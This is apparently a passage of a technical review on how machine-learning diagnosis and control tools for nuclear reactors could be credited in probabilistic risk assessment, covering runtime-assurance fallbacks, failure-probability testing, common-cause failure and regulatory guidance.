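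In the main test, one pump lost half its speed in 50 seconds, as in the training data. Without any action, the fuel would have reached 699 °C, above the safety limit of 685 °C. NAMAC recommended running the other pump at 150% of its normal speed, which kept the peak at 656 °C. But when the pump slowed down faster than in training, NAMAC sometimes predicted a safe temperature when the true one was unsafe. The team left the discrepancy checker out of these tests, so the results don't show whether it would have caught the mistakes in time.

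*Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that included the checker. The checker compared forecast and observed reactor power and fuel temperature 100 and 200 seconds into each run, and sent a scram command if the difference for either exceeded 10% of its starting value. The team chose this limit for demonstration. Three of 46 tests with different pump failures exceeded it, all with a complete and rapid loss of the pump's driving torque.

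The 10% limit seems too loose for fuel temperature. In the 5,000 simulated runs from which the team drew its training data, this temperature stayed between 92% and 107% of its normal value, so a forecast of no change would have passed every check. Ten percent is about 61 °C, while the normal temperature is only 79 °C below the safety limit.

The first check may also come too late. In the team's example, the pump began to fail 10 seconds into the run, so the first check came 90 seconds later. In the 2020 test without any action, the fuel reached its highest temperature after only 54 seconds. Both studies also paused the simulated reactor while NAMAC calculated its advice, so they did not measure the effect of that delay.

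The fuel temperature used in the check is also estimated rather than measured. It comes from NAMAC's own diagnosis network, so an error there could affect both the forecast and the value used to check it. Adding random noise of 0.1% to one sodium temperature raised that network's typical error from about 1.4 °C to 14 °C. The comparison with measured reactor power is more independent.

A scram is a sensible fallback for this accident. The reactor's emergency procedure also called for one if operators could not restore normal conditions. But crews often need a diagnosis tool only after the reactor has tripped, when a scram is no longer an option. They must still decide how to remove the decay heat, and the right choice may depend on the accident.

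### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a trusted backup overrides a person or complex controller when their actions are about to become unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach because testing and verification before use can't rule out surprises such as distribution shift. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a system saved a student F-16 pilot who had lost consciousness in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then automatically levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

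A common design, called Simplex, has three parts. A complex controller, which might be a neural network, normally runs the system. A simple controller, which engineers can verify, stands by, and a decision module switches to it when necessary.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. A car with speed v and maximum braking a needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop, so the brakes must take over while the wall is at least that far away. In a loss of feedwater, the equivalent limit is the last moment when feed and bleed can still prevent core damage.

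This approach has a major advantage over rejecting unfamiliar inputs because the decision module only has to recognise that the plant is approaching a state from which the backup could not recover, without having to recognise a new accident. However, it needs an accurate model to identify such states. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee based on a model no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from it. A broken pipe could easily make a plant differ from a model of normal operation. The decision module and the simple controller must also work correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states explicitly.

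Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, added runtime assurance to load-following networks like those in their earlier tests. A simulation predicted the effects of each proposed injection of boron or water over the next 30 minutes. If it showed the balance of power in the core going outside its limit, the conventional program took over. The table shows the share of runs that stayed within the limit throughout, across four network designs.

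| Controller | Familiar power changes | Sudden reversals missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 94–97% | 10–26% |
| Neural network with fallback | 99.8–99.9% | 98.5–98.7% |
| Conventional program alone | 100% | 100% |

The fallback prevented almost all the failures caused by the shift, although the check rejected only about 3% of the network's proposals. This is strong evidence that a good fallback can matter more than a good network. But the test included only runs the conventional program could handle alone, so the remaining failures happened because the network was in use. Some of its actions probably looked safe for the next 30 minutes but led to states the conventional program could not recover from. In other runs, where even the conventional program broke the limit, the combined system did about as badly. Beja-Battais and colleagues also note that the check depends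 on an accurate simulation, and their tests did not include accidents.

The decision to switch can instead depend on the AI's uncertainty. For an electricity grid, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) collects held-out cases in which the AI controller did much worse than a reference controller, then sets the uncertainty threshold so that a chosen share of these cases, such as 95%, would go to a conventional program. This rule limits missed detections, which conformal calibration does not, but only for the kinds of failure in the held-out cases, which would not include an accident that nobody had simulated.

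### Procedures that need no diagnosis

At existing plants, the crew is the fallback for many accident actions. In the 1970s, crews generally had to identify an accident before they could choose the right emergency procedure. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water while the reactor was losing coolant through a stuck valve. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, and its level was rising.

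After that accident, the industry developed symptom-based procedures, which tell crews how to respond to what the instruments show, whatever the cause. At many pressurized-water reactors, crews regularly check six safety functions, including whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, whether the core is cool enough and whether the steam generators can remove heat. If the steam generators have too little water and feedwater flow, the procedures tell the crew to restore feedwater or, if they can't, to start feed and bleed. A moderator dilution after shutdown could appear as rising neutron power, and the crew would respond by adding boron, even if a tool like SCOPE had failed to recognise the accident.

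These procedures still rely on working instruments, and some actions require a diagnosis. After a tube rupture, for example, the crew must find the damaged steam generator and isolate it to limit the release of radioactive steam.

Symptom-based procedures should lower both b and m, because crews check the safety functions regardless of what the tool reports. But they also limit how much the tool can help. If crews using these procedures already succeed in 99% of known accidents, even a perfect tool can reduce their failure probability by only one percentage point.

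Operators also train on simulators, so they might fail in an unfamiliar accident as easily as the tool does. Three Mile Island shows that training can mislead a crew, and analysts should not assume that b is small. If the crew and the tool both learned from a simulator with the same flaw, they might fail in the same accident. But operators, unlike a classifier, can follow procedures based on physical limits, question readings that don't make sense and ask engineers outside the control room for help. These options would help more in some sequences than in others, so b needs a separate estimate for each sequence.

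A crew who rely on a tool may also be a worse fallback than a crew who never had one. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper for the PSAM 18 risk assessment conference in July 2026, Bye (2026) asks whether operators will still be able to step in after a long period of only monitoring, and whether their skills will degrade. Both questions are open. By the formula, if lost skill or a late handover raised b from 0.05 to 0.10, the crew would fail twice as often in an unseen accident as they would have without the tool, even if the tool detected every such accident.

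Plants could reduce this problem by having crews practise with the tool switched off or giving wrong answers. Bye suggests, as "a wild idea", that AI could give operators a random mix of good and bad advice to keep them involved. Doing this in a training simulator would also help researchers estimate m by showing how often crews follow confident wrong advice and what happens when they do.

### Keeping the safety claim on conventional systems

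Bye mainly proposes confining the AI, and gives the example of a machine-learning controller for the level of a tank. If the controller has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for its intended use, and separate safety systems can limit the consequences if it fails. The safety claim can then rest on those parallel systems instead of the AI. Bye contrasts the 94% accuracy that might satisfy some AI engineers with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. Bye concludes that AI should not operate in safety systems or the control loop without human oversight and control.

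This is a sound way to use a tool whose failure probability nobody can defend, but it leaves very little to credit in accident sequences. The PRA would keep the failure probability for a crew working without the tool, and the owner would have to show that adding the tool did not raise it. The owner could still claim credit for benefits in normal operation, such as fewer reactor trips.

Even a confined AI controller can add to risk. If it loses control of a water level once a year, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, both will fail together about once in 10,000 years. With a conventional controller that lost control only once in ten years, this would happen about once in 100,000 years. The safety claim rests on the protection system in either case, but the AI makes the double failure ten times as frequent. Plant staff could find out fairly quickly that the controller was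 failing once a year.

A diagnosis tool is harder to confine, because its output goes to the same people who serve as its fallback. In a Simplex design, the neural network's recommendations don't affect the simple controller, but a diagnosis the crew has seen can still influence them. Bye notes that people can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right. A plant could hide the tool's diagnosis until the crew had recorded their own. This would make the two diagnoses more independent, but the tool could no longer speed up the crew's first diagnosis.

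An owner who wanted credit for the tool in accidents would have to go beyond Bye's proposal and show that crews did better with it in particular known accidents. The analysts would then have to subtract the harm it might do in unseen accidents.

### Retraining after a shift

Developers could retrain a tool after conditions change instead of relying on the fallback indefinitely. In the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller stays in charge after a switch. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) propose retraining the neural controller while the system runs and then giving control back to it. They tried this on systems including a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

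Retraining can also make a model worse, for example if it learns from a faulty sensor. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal—Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) describes a system that tests each new model before using it. The models forecast 77 measurements, including temperatures, pressures and flows, ten seconds ahead in a laboratory loop that resembles a pressurized-water reactor. While one model makes the forecasts, others train in the background. A new model can replace the current one only if its average error is lower and its largest errors are no worse. The system waits after each change before making another, and it returns to the previous model if the new one produces too many implausible values. Language-model agents can recommend or veto changes, but fixed rules determine whether a change is made.

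The team tested the system on two sets of conditions missing from the original training data. In one, they inserted a heat pipe that removed heat in a new way. In the other, power and flow followed an unfamiliar schedule.

| Method | Average error | Share of forecasts above the warning level |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 7.06 | 56.8% |
| Fixed rules only | 6.54 | 46.4% |
| Fixed rules, background training and five AI agents | 5.72 | 35.8% |

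The best-performing retraining method reduced the average error by 19%. The retrained models were more accurate than the original even on the old training data. But the average combines quantities with different units, some measurements still had large errors, and more than a third of forecasts remained above the warning level. With only two test transients, the results don't establish which retraining method is best.

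Lim and colleagues could retrain their models quickly because the true value arrived ten seconds after each forecast. A diagnosis tool can't be corrected this way during an accident, because nobody can label the readings until someone works out what has happened, and by then the crew may no longer need the tool. Retraining the tool on the crew's own diagnosis could also teach it any mistake in that diagnosis.

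Retraining after the accident would be more practical. Developers could simulate many variations of the event, add them to the training data and test the new version before any plant used it. The new version could help other plants in later accidents of the same type, although the first plant would still have had to rely on its fallback. The PRA would also need fresh evidence for the new version, because its failure probability could differ from the old one's even in accidents covered by both versions' training data.

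## Estimating a failure probability for accidents that were never observed

To credit a diagnosis tool in a PRA, an analyst needs to know how likely the tool is to fail in each accident sequence where a crew would use it, how uncertain that estimate is, and what else would probably fail at the same time. For diesel generators, analysts can draw on tens of thousands of recorded starts. A tool that has never been used in a real accident has no such record, so the estimates would have to come from tests, experience with similar equipment or expert judgement.

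### How many tests a failure probability needs

Suppose a tool fails with probability p each time a crew uses it, and one use does not affect the next. It will get through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is only 5%, a tool this unreliable would very likely have failed at least once. So n successes in a row allow the analyst to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

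n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure probability to rule out | Successful tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a tool's failure probability is below p takes about 3 ÷ p tests, provided the tool succeeds in every one. If it got three of 300 accidents wrong, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability would be about 2.6%, instead of the 1% it would have with no errors.

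Real accidents are far too rare to provide this many cases, but developers can simulate them. Running 29,956 simulations would take almost four years on the computer that generated the NPPAD data set, or about two weeks on 100 such computers.

But simulated runs only show how the tool performs under the conditions the simulator represents, and adding more runs would not reduce the difference between the simulator and the plant.

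### When tests and use have different mixes of accidents

Nuclear engineers already use this kind of testing for conventional software. Before the Sizewell B plant opened in Britain, its computer-based protection system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 0.001. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, point out that such a claim assumes the different types of accident are as common in the tests as in use, and they work out what happens when this is not true.

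Let wᵢ be the share of tests that come from accident type i, uᵢ its share of the demands in use, and pᵢ the tool's failure probability in that type. The average failure probability is Σ wᵢpᵢ in the tests and Σ uᵢpᵢ in use. Each uᵢ equals wᵢ multiplied by the ratio uᵢ ÷ wᵢ. If S is the largest of these ratios, then:

Σ uᵢpᵢ ≤ S × Σ wᵢpᵢ

So an accident type that is ten times as common in use as in the tests could make the tool fail up to ten times as often. If there were nᵢ tests of each type and no failures, the 95% upper bound for use is approximately:

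bound = ln(20) × largest value of uᵢ ÷ nᵢ

In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five types of demand, with only six tests of the rarest type. If the mix of demands in use matches the tests, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.001. If the rarest type instead makes up 10.2% of demands, its share is 51 times the 0.2% it had in the tests, so S is 51 and the formula gives a bound of 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, because six successes can't rule out a failure probability of 39% for that type, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%. An older formula, which averages over the types, gives 0.002, about a twentieth of the exact bound.

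Developers can fix this with fairly few extra tests if they know which type has too few. Adding 300 tests of the rarest type lowers the bound to 0.0022, and adding 300 of every type brings it back to 0.001.

If an accident type was never tested, S is infinite and the inequality gives no bound. But a failure probability can't exceed 1, so an untested type can add at most its own share of demands to the average. A type that accounts for one demand in 10,000 adds no more than 0.0001.

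A PRA, however, weights failures by the harm they do. Bishop and Povyakalo's method can account for this if the analyst replaces each type's share of demands with its share of the risk weights, f × c. The table shows this substitution for the earlier invented example of a tool used in three sequences, and compares two ways to divide 3,000 tests.

| Sequence | Share of uses | Share of risk weight | Tests divided by use | Tests divided by risk |
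|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99% | 0.7% | 2,970 | 20 |
| Uncommon | 1% | 66.2% | 30 | 1,987 |
| Rare | 0.01% | 33.1% | 0 | 993 |
| **95% bound, average over uses** | | | 0.0011 | 0.14 |
| **95% bound, weighted by risk** | | | 0.39 | 0.001 |

Suppose the 3,000 tests are allocated in proportion to how often each type of event occurs in use, and the tool passes them all. The analyst could then claim that the tool fails in at most about one use in 900, but could not rule out a risk-weighted failure probability of 39%, mostly because the rare sequence was never tested. Allocating the same number of tests in proportion to risk would lower that bound to 0.1%, but the analyst would know little about how the tool performs on ordinary trips, where mistakes do almost no harm.

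Bishop and Povyakalo also suggest a minimum number of tests, such as five, for every type. For 50 rare types, this would add at most 250 tests to the about 4,600 needed to show a failure probability of 0.001 with 99% confidence. The minimum protects the average over demands if some rare types are more common than expected. It provides little evidence about any one type, since five successes are consistent with a failure probability as high as 45%.

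### Testing protection software on scenarios from a PRA

Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, used a PRA to decide which tests to run. Their project for the NRC tested a digital control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. Researchers there expose samples to radiation in loops of piping with their own coolant, and the system must shut the reactor down if flow, pressure or temperature in a loop goes out of limits. The tests had four steps:

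1. The team took 200 combinations of equipment failures from the reactor's PRA that would require a shutdown. They drew 10,000 samples from these in proportion to how often each combination should occur.
2. For each sample, they drew details that the PRA leaves out. For example, a valve might take anywhere from 15 to 45 seconds to close.
3. The RELAP5 code calculated the resulting readings.
4. A computer fed the readings to the real control hardware and recorded when it sent a shutdown signal.

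The team concluded that the system passed all 10,000 tests. To estimate its failure probability, they started with a prior distribution in which every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, then updated it with the results. After n successes and no failures, the mean of the updated distribution is 1 ÷ (n + 2). Here the distribution gives the figures a PRA needs: a mean of about 0.0001, a 95th percentile of 0.0003 and an error factor of about 4.

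The estimate depends on the prior, the assumption made before any testing. Another common prior, which Chu and colleagues mention, would halve the mean after 10,000 tests, but a factor of two hardly matters at that point. With no tests, both priors give a mean of 0.5, so an analyst who used that figure for an untested accident would only be restating the assumption.

The definition of failure mattered much more. In the final round of tests, 45 shutdown signals seemed to arrive late. The team traced the delays to small inaccuracies in the input and output hardware and did not count them as software failures. Counting them would have made the mean 46 times as high, at 0.0046. Developers of a diagnosis tool would likewise have to decide whether a correct diagnosis that came too late to help counts as a failure.

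The 10,000 tests were also very unevenly spread. Three equipment failures account for 86% of the demands in the PRA, while a pipe break in the loop accounts for 0.1% and would have appeared in about 11 tests. Eleven successes alone can't rule out a failure probability of 24%. This matters less for this system because the software compares a few readings with fixed limits, whatever caused the disturbance. A success after a pump failure is therefore good evidence that the software would also succeed after a pipe break that lowers the same flow.

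A neural network's success in one accident is much weaker evidence that it will succeed in another. Wood and colleagues' networks, for example, missed steam generator breaks. Analysts would therefore need to test the network and estimate its failure probability separately for each accident sequence. Showing a failure probability below 0.01 in each of 200 sequences would take 59,800 successful runs, which is feasible with a fast simulator but much harder with a detailed system code.

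PRA scenarios are also incomplete, because each combination lists only the failures needed to cause the outcome, and other equipment may have failed too. Chu and colleagues note that these extra failures could make the software behave differently. They suggest choosing the state of the remaining equipment at random, but leave the details to later work. This random selection might be the most valuable part of the test for a learned tool, because a failed pump that doesn't affect the outcome could still change the readings enough to change the diagnosis.

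Chu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. All the runs began at full power, and the simulation represented failures in the loop's outer cooling circuits only by changing how fast heat left the loop. The team says the effect of such simplifications is difficult to quantify, so the range from the 10,000 tests does not include it.

### Which assumptions carry over to a learned tool

According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the international safety standard IEC 61508 lists five assumptions behind the zero-failure rule. The table compares how well they hold for protection software and for a learned diagnosis tool.

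| Assumption | Protection software | Learned diagnosis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tests match the mix of demands in use | A PRA can supply the mix | A PRA can supply the mix, but small differences in the readings may matter more |
| Tests are independent | The software restarts in the same state after each trip | True for separately simulated accidents, but not for overlapping parts of one run |
| Testers can detect every failure | Every simulated accident should cause a trip | The simulated accident is known, but a useful answer also depends on timing and accuracy |
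| There are more than 100 tests | Easy to meet | Easy to meet with simulations |
| No test fails | Developers correct the software and start again | Some failures are usual, and retraining can change every answer |

Starting again after a failure is harder for a learned tool. If developers add the failed runs to the training data, they can't test the new version on those runs, so they need fresh ones, and the count of successes goes back to zero. If they repeated this until one version passed, the final result would look better than it is unless they reported every attempt.

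The assumption that tests are independent is easier to relax. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive cautious bounds for systems that pass every test, and include the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation. This would help with simulated accidents that resemble each other, but it provides no evidence about accidents that nobody simulated.

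Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, designed a method specifically for learned classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that one label should be correct throughout each cell. For each cell they estimate uᵢ, the probability that an input encountered in use falls in that cell, and pᵢ, the fraction of inputs in the cell that the classifier labels wrongly. The overall failure probability is again Σ uᵢpᵢ. They test many slightly different inputs in each cell, which gives them more information from each labelled example than an ordinary test would.

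In an artificial problem with two inputs, the method used 62,500 cells and estimated a failure probability of 0.5%, versus an error rate of 1.8% on ordinary test data. Dividing 19 plant signals as finely would require 250¹⁹ cells. For images, the team instead compressed each input to 8 or 16 numbers and examined randomly selected small regions around real examples.

The method depends on seven assumptions, and two of them fail for unseen accidents. One is that the data used to estimate uᵢ represent future use, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such data may not be available. Plant records contain almost no accidents, so cells typical of a rare accident would get almost no weight. The other is that the classifier's majority answer is correct in any cell with no labelled example. If a classifier confidently misclassified every moderator dilution as a tube rupture, the method would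 give those cells a failure rate of zero. Zhao and colleagues say this assumption is a strong one where a model does badly throughout a region.

They also doubt that any other method is as rigorous with weaker assumptions. For known accidents, their approach could show whether a small change in the readings would change the diagnosis, which a test set with one run per break size might not reveal.

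### Closeness to the training data as a probability

Idaho National Laboratory has a framework for estimating the risk from digital systems in nuclear plants. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, describe its methods for conventional software, which derive failure probabilities from likely human errors in development or from defects found in testing. For machine learning, the framework uses a different method, called DARE, which resembles LADDR in measuring how close each new case is to the training data. It calculates:

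r = Q × μ

Q is the model's performance on its training data, and μ is the new case's average closeness to a few training examples, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team calls r the "instantaneous success rate" and describes it as the probability that the model will be right about the new case.

The value of r depends, through μ, on a width that the user chooses, so r is not this probability. If an analyst averaged r over a simulated accident sequence and subtracted the result from 1, the resulting failure probability would depend on that width too. Suppose a model is perfect on its training data and a new case differs from the nearest examples by 1 °C in one variable. With widths of 5 °C and 20 °C, both used in the Idaho tests, r is 0.53 and 0.85. The implied failure probability drops from 47% to 15%, although neither the model nor the accident has changed.

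Shorthill and colleagues are cautious about using r in a risk calculation. They try a standard formula that treats 1 − r as a failure rate, so reliability falls with each input the model handles. If r is 0.95, reliability falls to 37% after 20 inputs. They point out that software does not wear out with use and that the formula gives unstable results. They describe a simpler version, which multiplies Q by the average of μ, as preliminary and possibly incomplete. They recommend calculating closeness during operation and using it to reject doubtful outputs.

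Their tests give better evidence about rejection than about r. DARE checked a network's fuel temperature estimates in 255 simulated pump failures similar to the training data. It accepted 383,643 correct estimates and no wrong ones, and rejected about 11% of the correct estimates. Each pump failure supplied 2,000 estimates, a tenth of a second apart, so the estimates are not independent tests. If they were, the analyst could claim a failure probability below one in 100,000. By the zero-failure rule, 255 accidents support an upper bound of only about 1.2% on the failure probability per accident, and only for pump failures like those in the test.

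### What operating records can supply

Analysts could avoid some of these problems by counting failures at real plants, but the records are incomplete even for conventional digital equipment. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reviewed two American databases, one of events that plants must report to the NRC and the other a broader industry collection.

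| | Reports to the NRC, 2016–2023 | Industry database, 1997–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital system events | 43 | 636 (potential) |
| Related to hardware | 23 | 489 |
| Related to software | 20 | 178 |

In the industry database, 31 events involved both hardware and software, so they count in both rows. The events reported to the NRC included 19 unexpected reactor trips, about 5.6% of all such trips in the period. This figure is useful for a PRA because it shows how often digital failures start a disturbance.

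The review could not estimate routine failure probabilities for digital components. It had failure counts, but the databases do not consistently record how many devices were in service, how long they ran or how often the plant needed them. A count of diesel generator failures would be just as uninformative without the number of attempted starts. The cause was also unknown for 88.5% of the hardware events and 61.2% of the software events.

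Plants could start keeping better records of how AI tools perform now. Each record would need the version of the tool, the plant conditions, the tool's output, whether the crew relied on that output, and the correct answer. Plants would have to record successful uses as well as failures. The records would soon show how a tool performs in ordinary trips and whether it behaves as it did in the simulator, but they would include almost no tube ruptures for decades.

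### Tools that fail together

Third, an analyst needs the probability that a tool fails along with something else. In a common-cause failure, several items fail for the same reason, as when two generators share a bad batch of fuel. Learned tools can fail together because they share training data.

Suppose a plant uses two diagnosis networks and acts only when they agree. Both learned from the same simulations. In familiar accidents, which make up 99% of demands, each fails with a probability of 0.001. In unfamiliar ones, each fails with a probability of 0.9. Each network's overall failure probability is then about 0.01. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 suggests that both fail together once in 10,000 demands. The correct calculation treats the two kinds of accident separately:

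0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.0081

Both networks fail about once in 123 demands, which is 81 times as often as the multiplication suggests. This happens even though, within each kind of accident, one network's failure makes the other's no more likely. In general, if two tools have the same failure probability p in each accident, and p varies between accidents:

probability that both fail = (average of p)² + variance of p

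The variance is large when a tool performs very well in some accidents and very badly in others. Giving the second network a different design would not help much if the failures occurred because accidents were missing from the training data. Training it on different accidents, or on simulations from a different system code, could help more.

The failure probability is harder to estimate for a tool combined with a detector. Suppose a tool gives wrong answers in 1% of demands and a detector catches 83% of unknown accidents in tests. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.17 gives an estimate that wrong answers go undetected in 0.17% of demands. But if the wrong answers mostly came in accidents like moderator dilution, of which SCOPE missed 91%, the figure could be close to 0.9%. An error in the simulator might be even worse. If the simulated readings for a tube rupture closely matched those of a real accident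 of another kind, the same error would make the tool mislabel the real accident and the detector fail to flag it.

Analysts who know nothing about the dependence can still set a limit, because two items can't both fail more often than the more reliable one fails. For the two networks, this limit is 0.01. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, look for a figure between this limit and the one for full independence, starting from an assessor's confidence that the dependence is "not worse than independence". If the assessor is 90% confident and assumes the worst otherwise, the estimate is at most 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.0011, which is about 11 times the 0.0001 for full independence.

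Developers could measure part of the dependence by withholding the same accidents from both tools' training data and counting how often both tools fail on each one. The result would apply to those accidents, but others might affect the tools differently.

Liu and colleagues distinguish between internal and external common-cause failures, which would help analysts put such failures in a PRA. In an internal failure, redundant digital components fail from a shared cause, and the two networks above would be an example. In an external failure, one digital failure affects several plant systems or operator actions, and Liu and colleagues recommend showing these connections explicitly in the risk model. A wrong diagnosis could be external if it went to the crew, a forecasting tool and engineers outside the control room. An analyst who gave each of them a separate chance of noticing the mistake would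 overestimate the protection.

### Accidents missing from the list

All the calculations so far start from a list of accident sequences. An error factor covers uncertainty about the numbers on that list, but not about whether the list is complete. An analyst's options depend on where an accident is missing.

| Accident sequence | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|
| In the PRA, the training data and the tests | Estimate the failure probability from the tests |
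| In the PRA and the tests, but not the training data | Estimate it from the tests, and expect it to be high |
| In the PRA, but not the tests | Simulate the accident, or assume that the tool always fails |
| Not in the PRA | Look for the accident, since it has no place in the sum |

Assuming that the tool is certain to fail is a sound way to treat an accident in the third row. The tool then gets no credit, but the analyst still has to account for any harm from misleading advice. The assumption also gives developers a reason to simulate the sequences that matter most, since every successful test could justify some credit.

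For accidents in the last row, operating history sets only a weak upper limit on frequency. If an unlisted kind of initiating event never occurred in the American fleet's 3,125 reactor critical years from 1988 to 2022, its frequency is below about 3 ÷ 3,125, or one in 1,000 per year, with 95% confidence. That limit is at least 45 times as high as the total core damage frequencies in the Nuclear Energy Institute's calculation. Other systems would prevent core damage in most such events, but operating history alone can't show this.

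A plant's PRA has this gap whether or not the plant uses AI. But pumps and symptom-based procedures can work without a diagnosis, so an accident missing from the list is much more likely to make a classifier fail than to make them fail.

Analysts sometimes deal with incompleteness by adding a margin to the final result. This is easy to do, but a margin of, for example, 10% is hard to justify because it can't be calculated from the data. Searching for missing accidents is more productive. Staff could combine failures at random in a simulator, look for runs in which the tool is confidently wrong, and check whether the PRA already includes those accidents. Each discovery would improve both the risk model and the training data, though the search could never show that no missing accidents remained.

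### Expert judgement as a substitute

PRAs already use expert judgement where data are scarce, especially for human error. Experts might similarly estimate how often a diagnosis tool would fail in an accident that nobody has simulated. They might give the failure probability a median of 0.01 and an error factor of 10, which means it is probably between 0.001 and 0.1. If the distribution is lognormal, as analysts often assume, the mean would be 0.027, and the PRA could use it like any other number.

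Experts need some experience of similar failures to make a good estimate. Human reliability analysts have watched many crews in simulators and know how stress, time pressure and poor procedures affect them. Nobody has comparable experience of how neural networks behave in unfamiliar nuclear accidents. In tests, a small design choice or even the random seed has greatly changed how many unknown accidents a tool detected. Even an expert who knew the accident and the tool's design well would have had little basis for choosing a failure probability.

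Judgement adds a lot of uncertainty even for conventional software. One of the Idaho methods uses a table that links types of programming defect to types of failure. To build it, a researcher had to read and classify about 1,000 reports, spending five to ten minutes on each. Shorthill and colleagues report uncertainties of more than 100% for some entries in the table, including a 7% entry with an uncertainty of 291%. They attribute this to human judgement and limited data, and tried using a language-processing program to classify the reports more consistently.

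Researchers could test how well experts estimate these probabilities. They would describe a tool and its training data to a panel, name several accidents absent from that data, and ask for a failure probability and range for each. They would then run the tool on simulations of those accidents and count how often its true failure rate fell within the panel's range. If 90% ranges contained the true rate about nine times out of ten, and were narrow enough to be useful, an analyst would have some reason to trust the panel's estimate for another accident. If they contained it only half the time, the analyst would know to widen the ranges. The test could only include accidents that someone had thought of and could simulate.

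Experts can judge other parts of the calculation more reliably. Operators and trainers can judge which wrong diagnoses would lead a crew to skip an important action, and engineers can judge which accidents would produce similar readings. Those judgements would help analysts choose which sequences to simulate first and estimate c, the probability that a wrong output leads to core damage.

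## What regulators and safety bodies ask for

A plant owner who wants to credit an AI tool in a risk assessment has to persuade a regulator as well as the plant's own analysts. Regulators in Britain, the United States, Canada and Sweden have published or commissioned work on AI in nuclear plants. Most of it explains why such tools are hard to assess, and very little of it is binding.

### Requirements, guidance and commissioned research

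British law requires plant owners to keep risks as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing each risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This duty covers AI tools just as it covers pumps and procedures. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also use safety assessment principles and technical guides, which are guidance rather than law. Under this guidance, they look for evidence that the developers of a computer-based system followed good practice at every stage, and for an independent assessment of the finished system.

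ONR commissioned two reports on AI from the safety consultancy Adelard. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) found the principles strong but concluded that the guidance would need interpretation before inspectors could apply it to machine learning. It also covered safety monitors and listed Bayesian inference as one way to strengthen a reliability claim. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) deals directly with unfamiliar inputs and reliability. Both reports advise the regulator, and owners do not have to follow them.

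The US NRC published a strategic plan for AI covering fiscal years 2023 to 2027. According to Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023), the agency expected licence applications involving AI within a few years. The plan sets tasks for the agency, not requirements for plants, and gives no method for crediting an AI tool in a PRA. As Håkansson and Blackett describe it, the NRC would check whether its guidance needed updating and study how to assess data quality, uncertainty and risk analysis. According to the plan, more autonomous systems may need closer scrutiny.

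The Canadian, British and American regulators also wrote a joint paper, CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024), which offers principles for everyone who develops or uses AI in nuclear applications. They state that the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance. They thought AI standards specific to the nuclear industry were unlikely in the near future, and suggested starting from existing nuclear standards.

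In a review commissioned by the Swedish regulator, Håkansson and Blackett found no clear path for licensing AI, especially in safety-critical uses. Their views are not necessarily the regulator's. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had called for a roadmap to guide regulators and planned a technical document for late 2024 on the safety implications of AI at nuclear plants. IAEA technical documents provide information and do not bind plant owners.

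Plants can still use AI where safety doesn't depend on it. The Oskarshamn plant in Sweden, for example, uses a machine-learning tool to find anomalies in its process data and give early warning of faults. A plant owner who wanted credit for an AI tool in an accident would have to base the case on general rules and on advice written for other purposes.

### What the training data should cover

Adelard would expect an owner to show that a tool's data are relevant to its intended use, trustworthy, and sufficient for training and testing. The data should cover every condition in which the tool is meant to work, including accidents and failures of other equipment such as sensors. Adelard points out that plants often rely most on a safety function in abnormal conditions, which make up a tiny share of real plant data.

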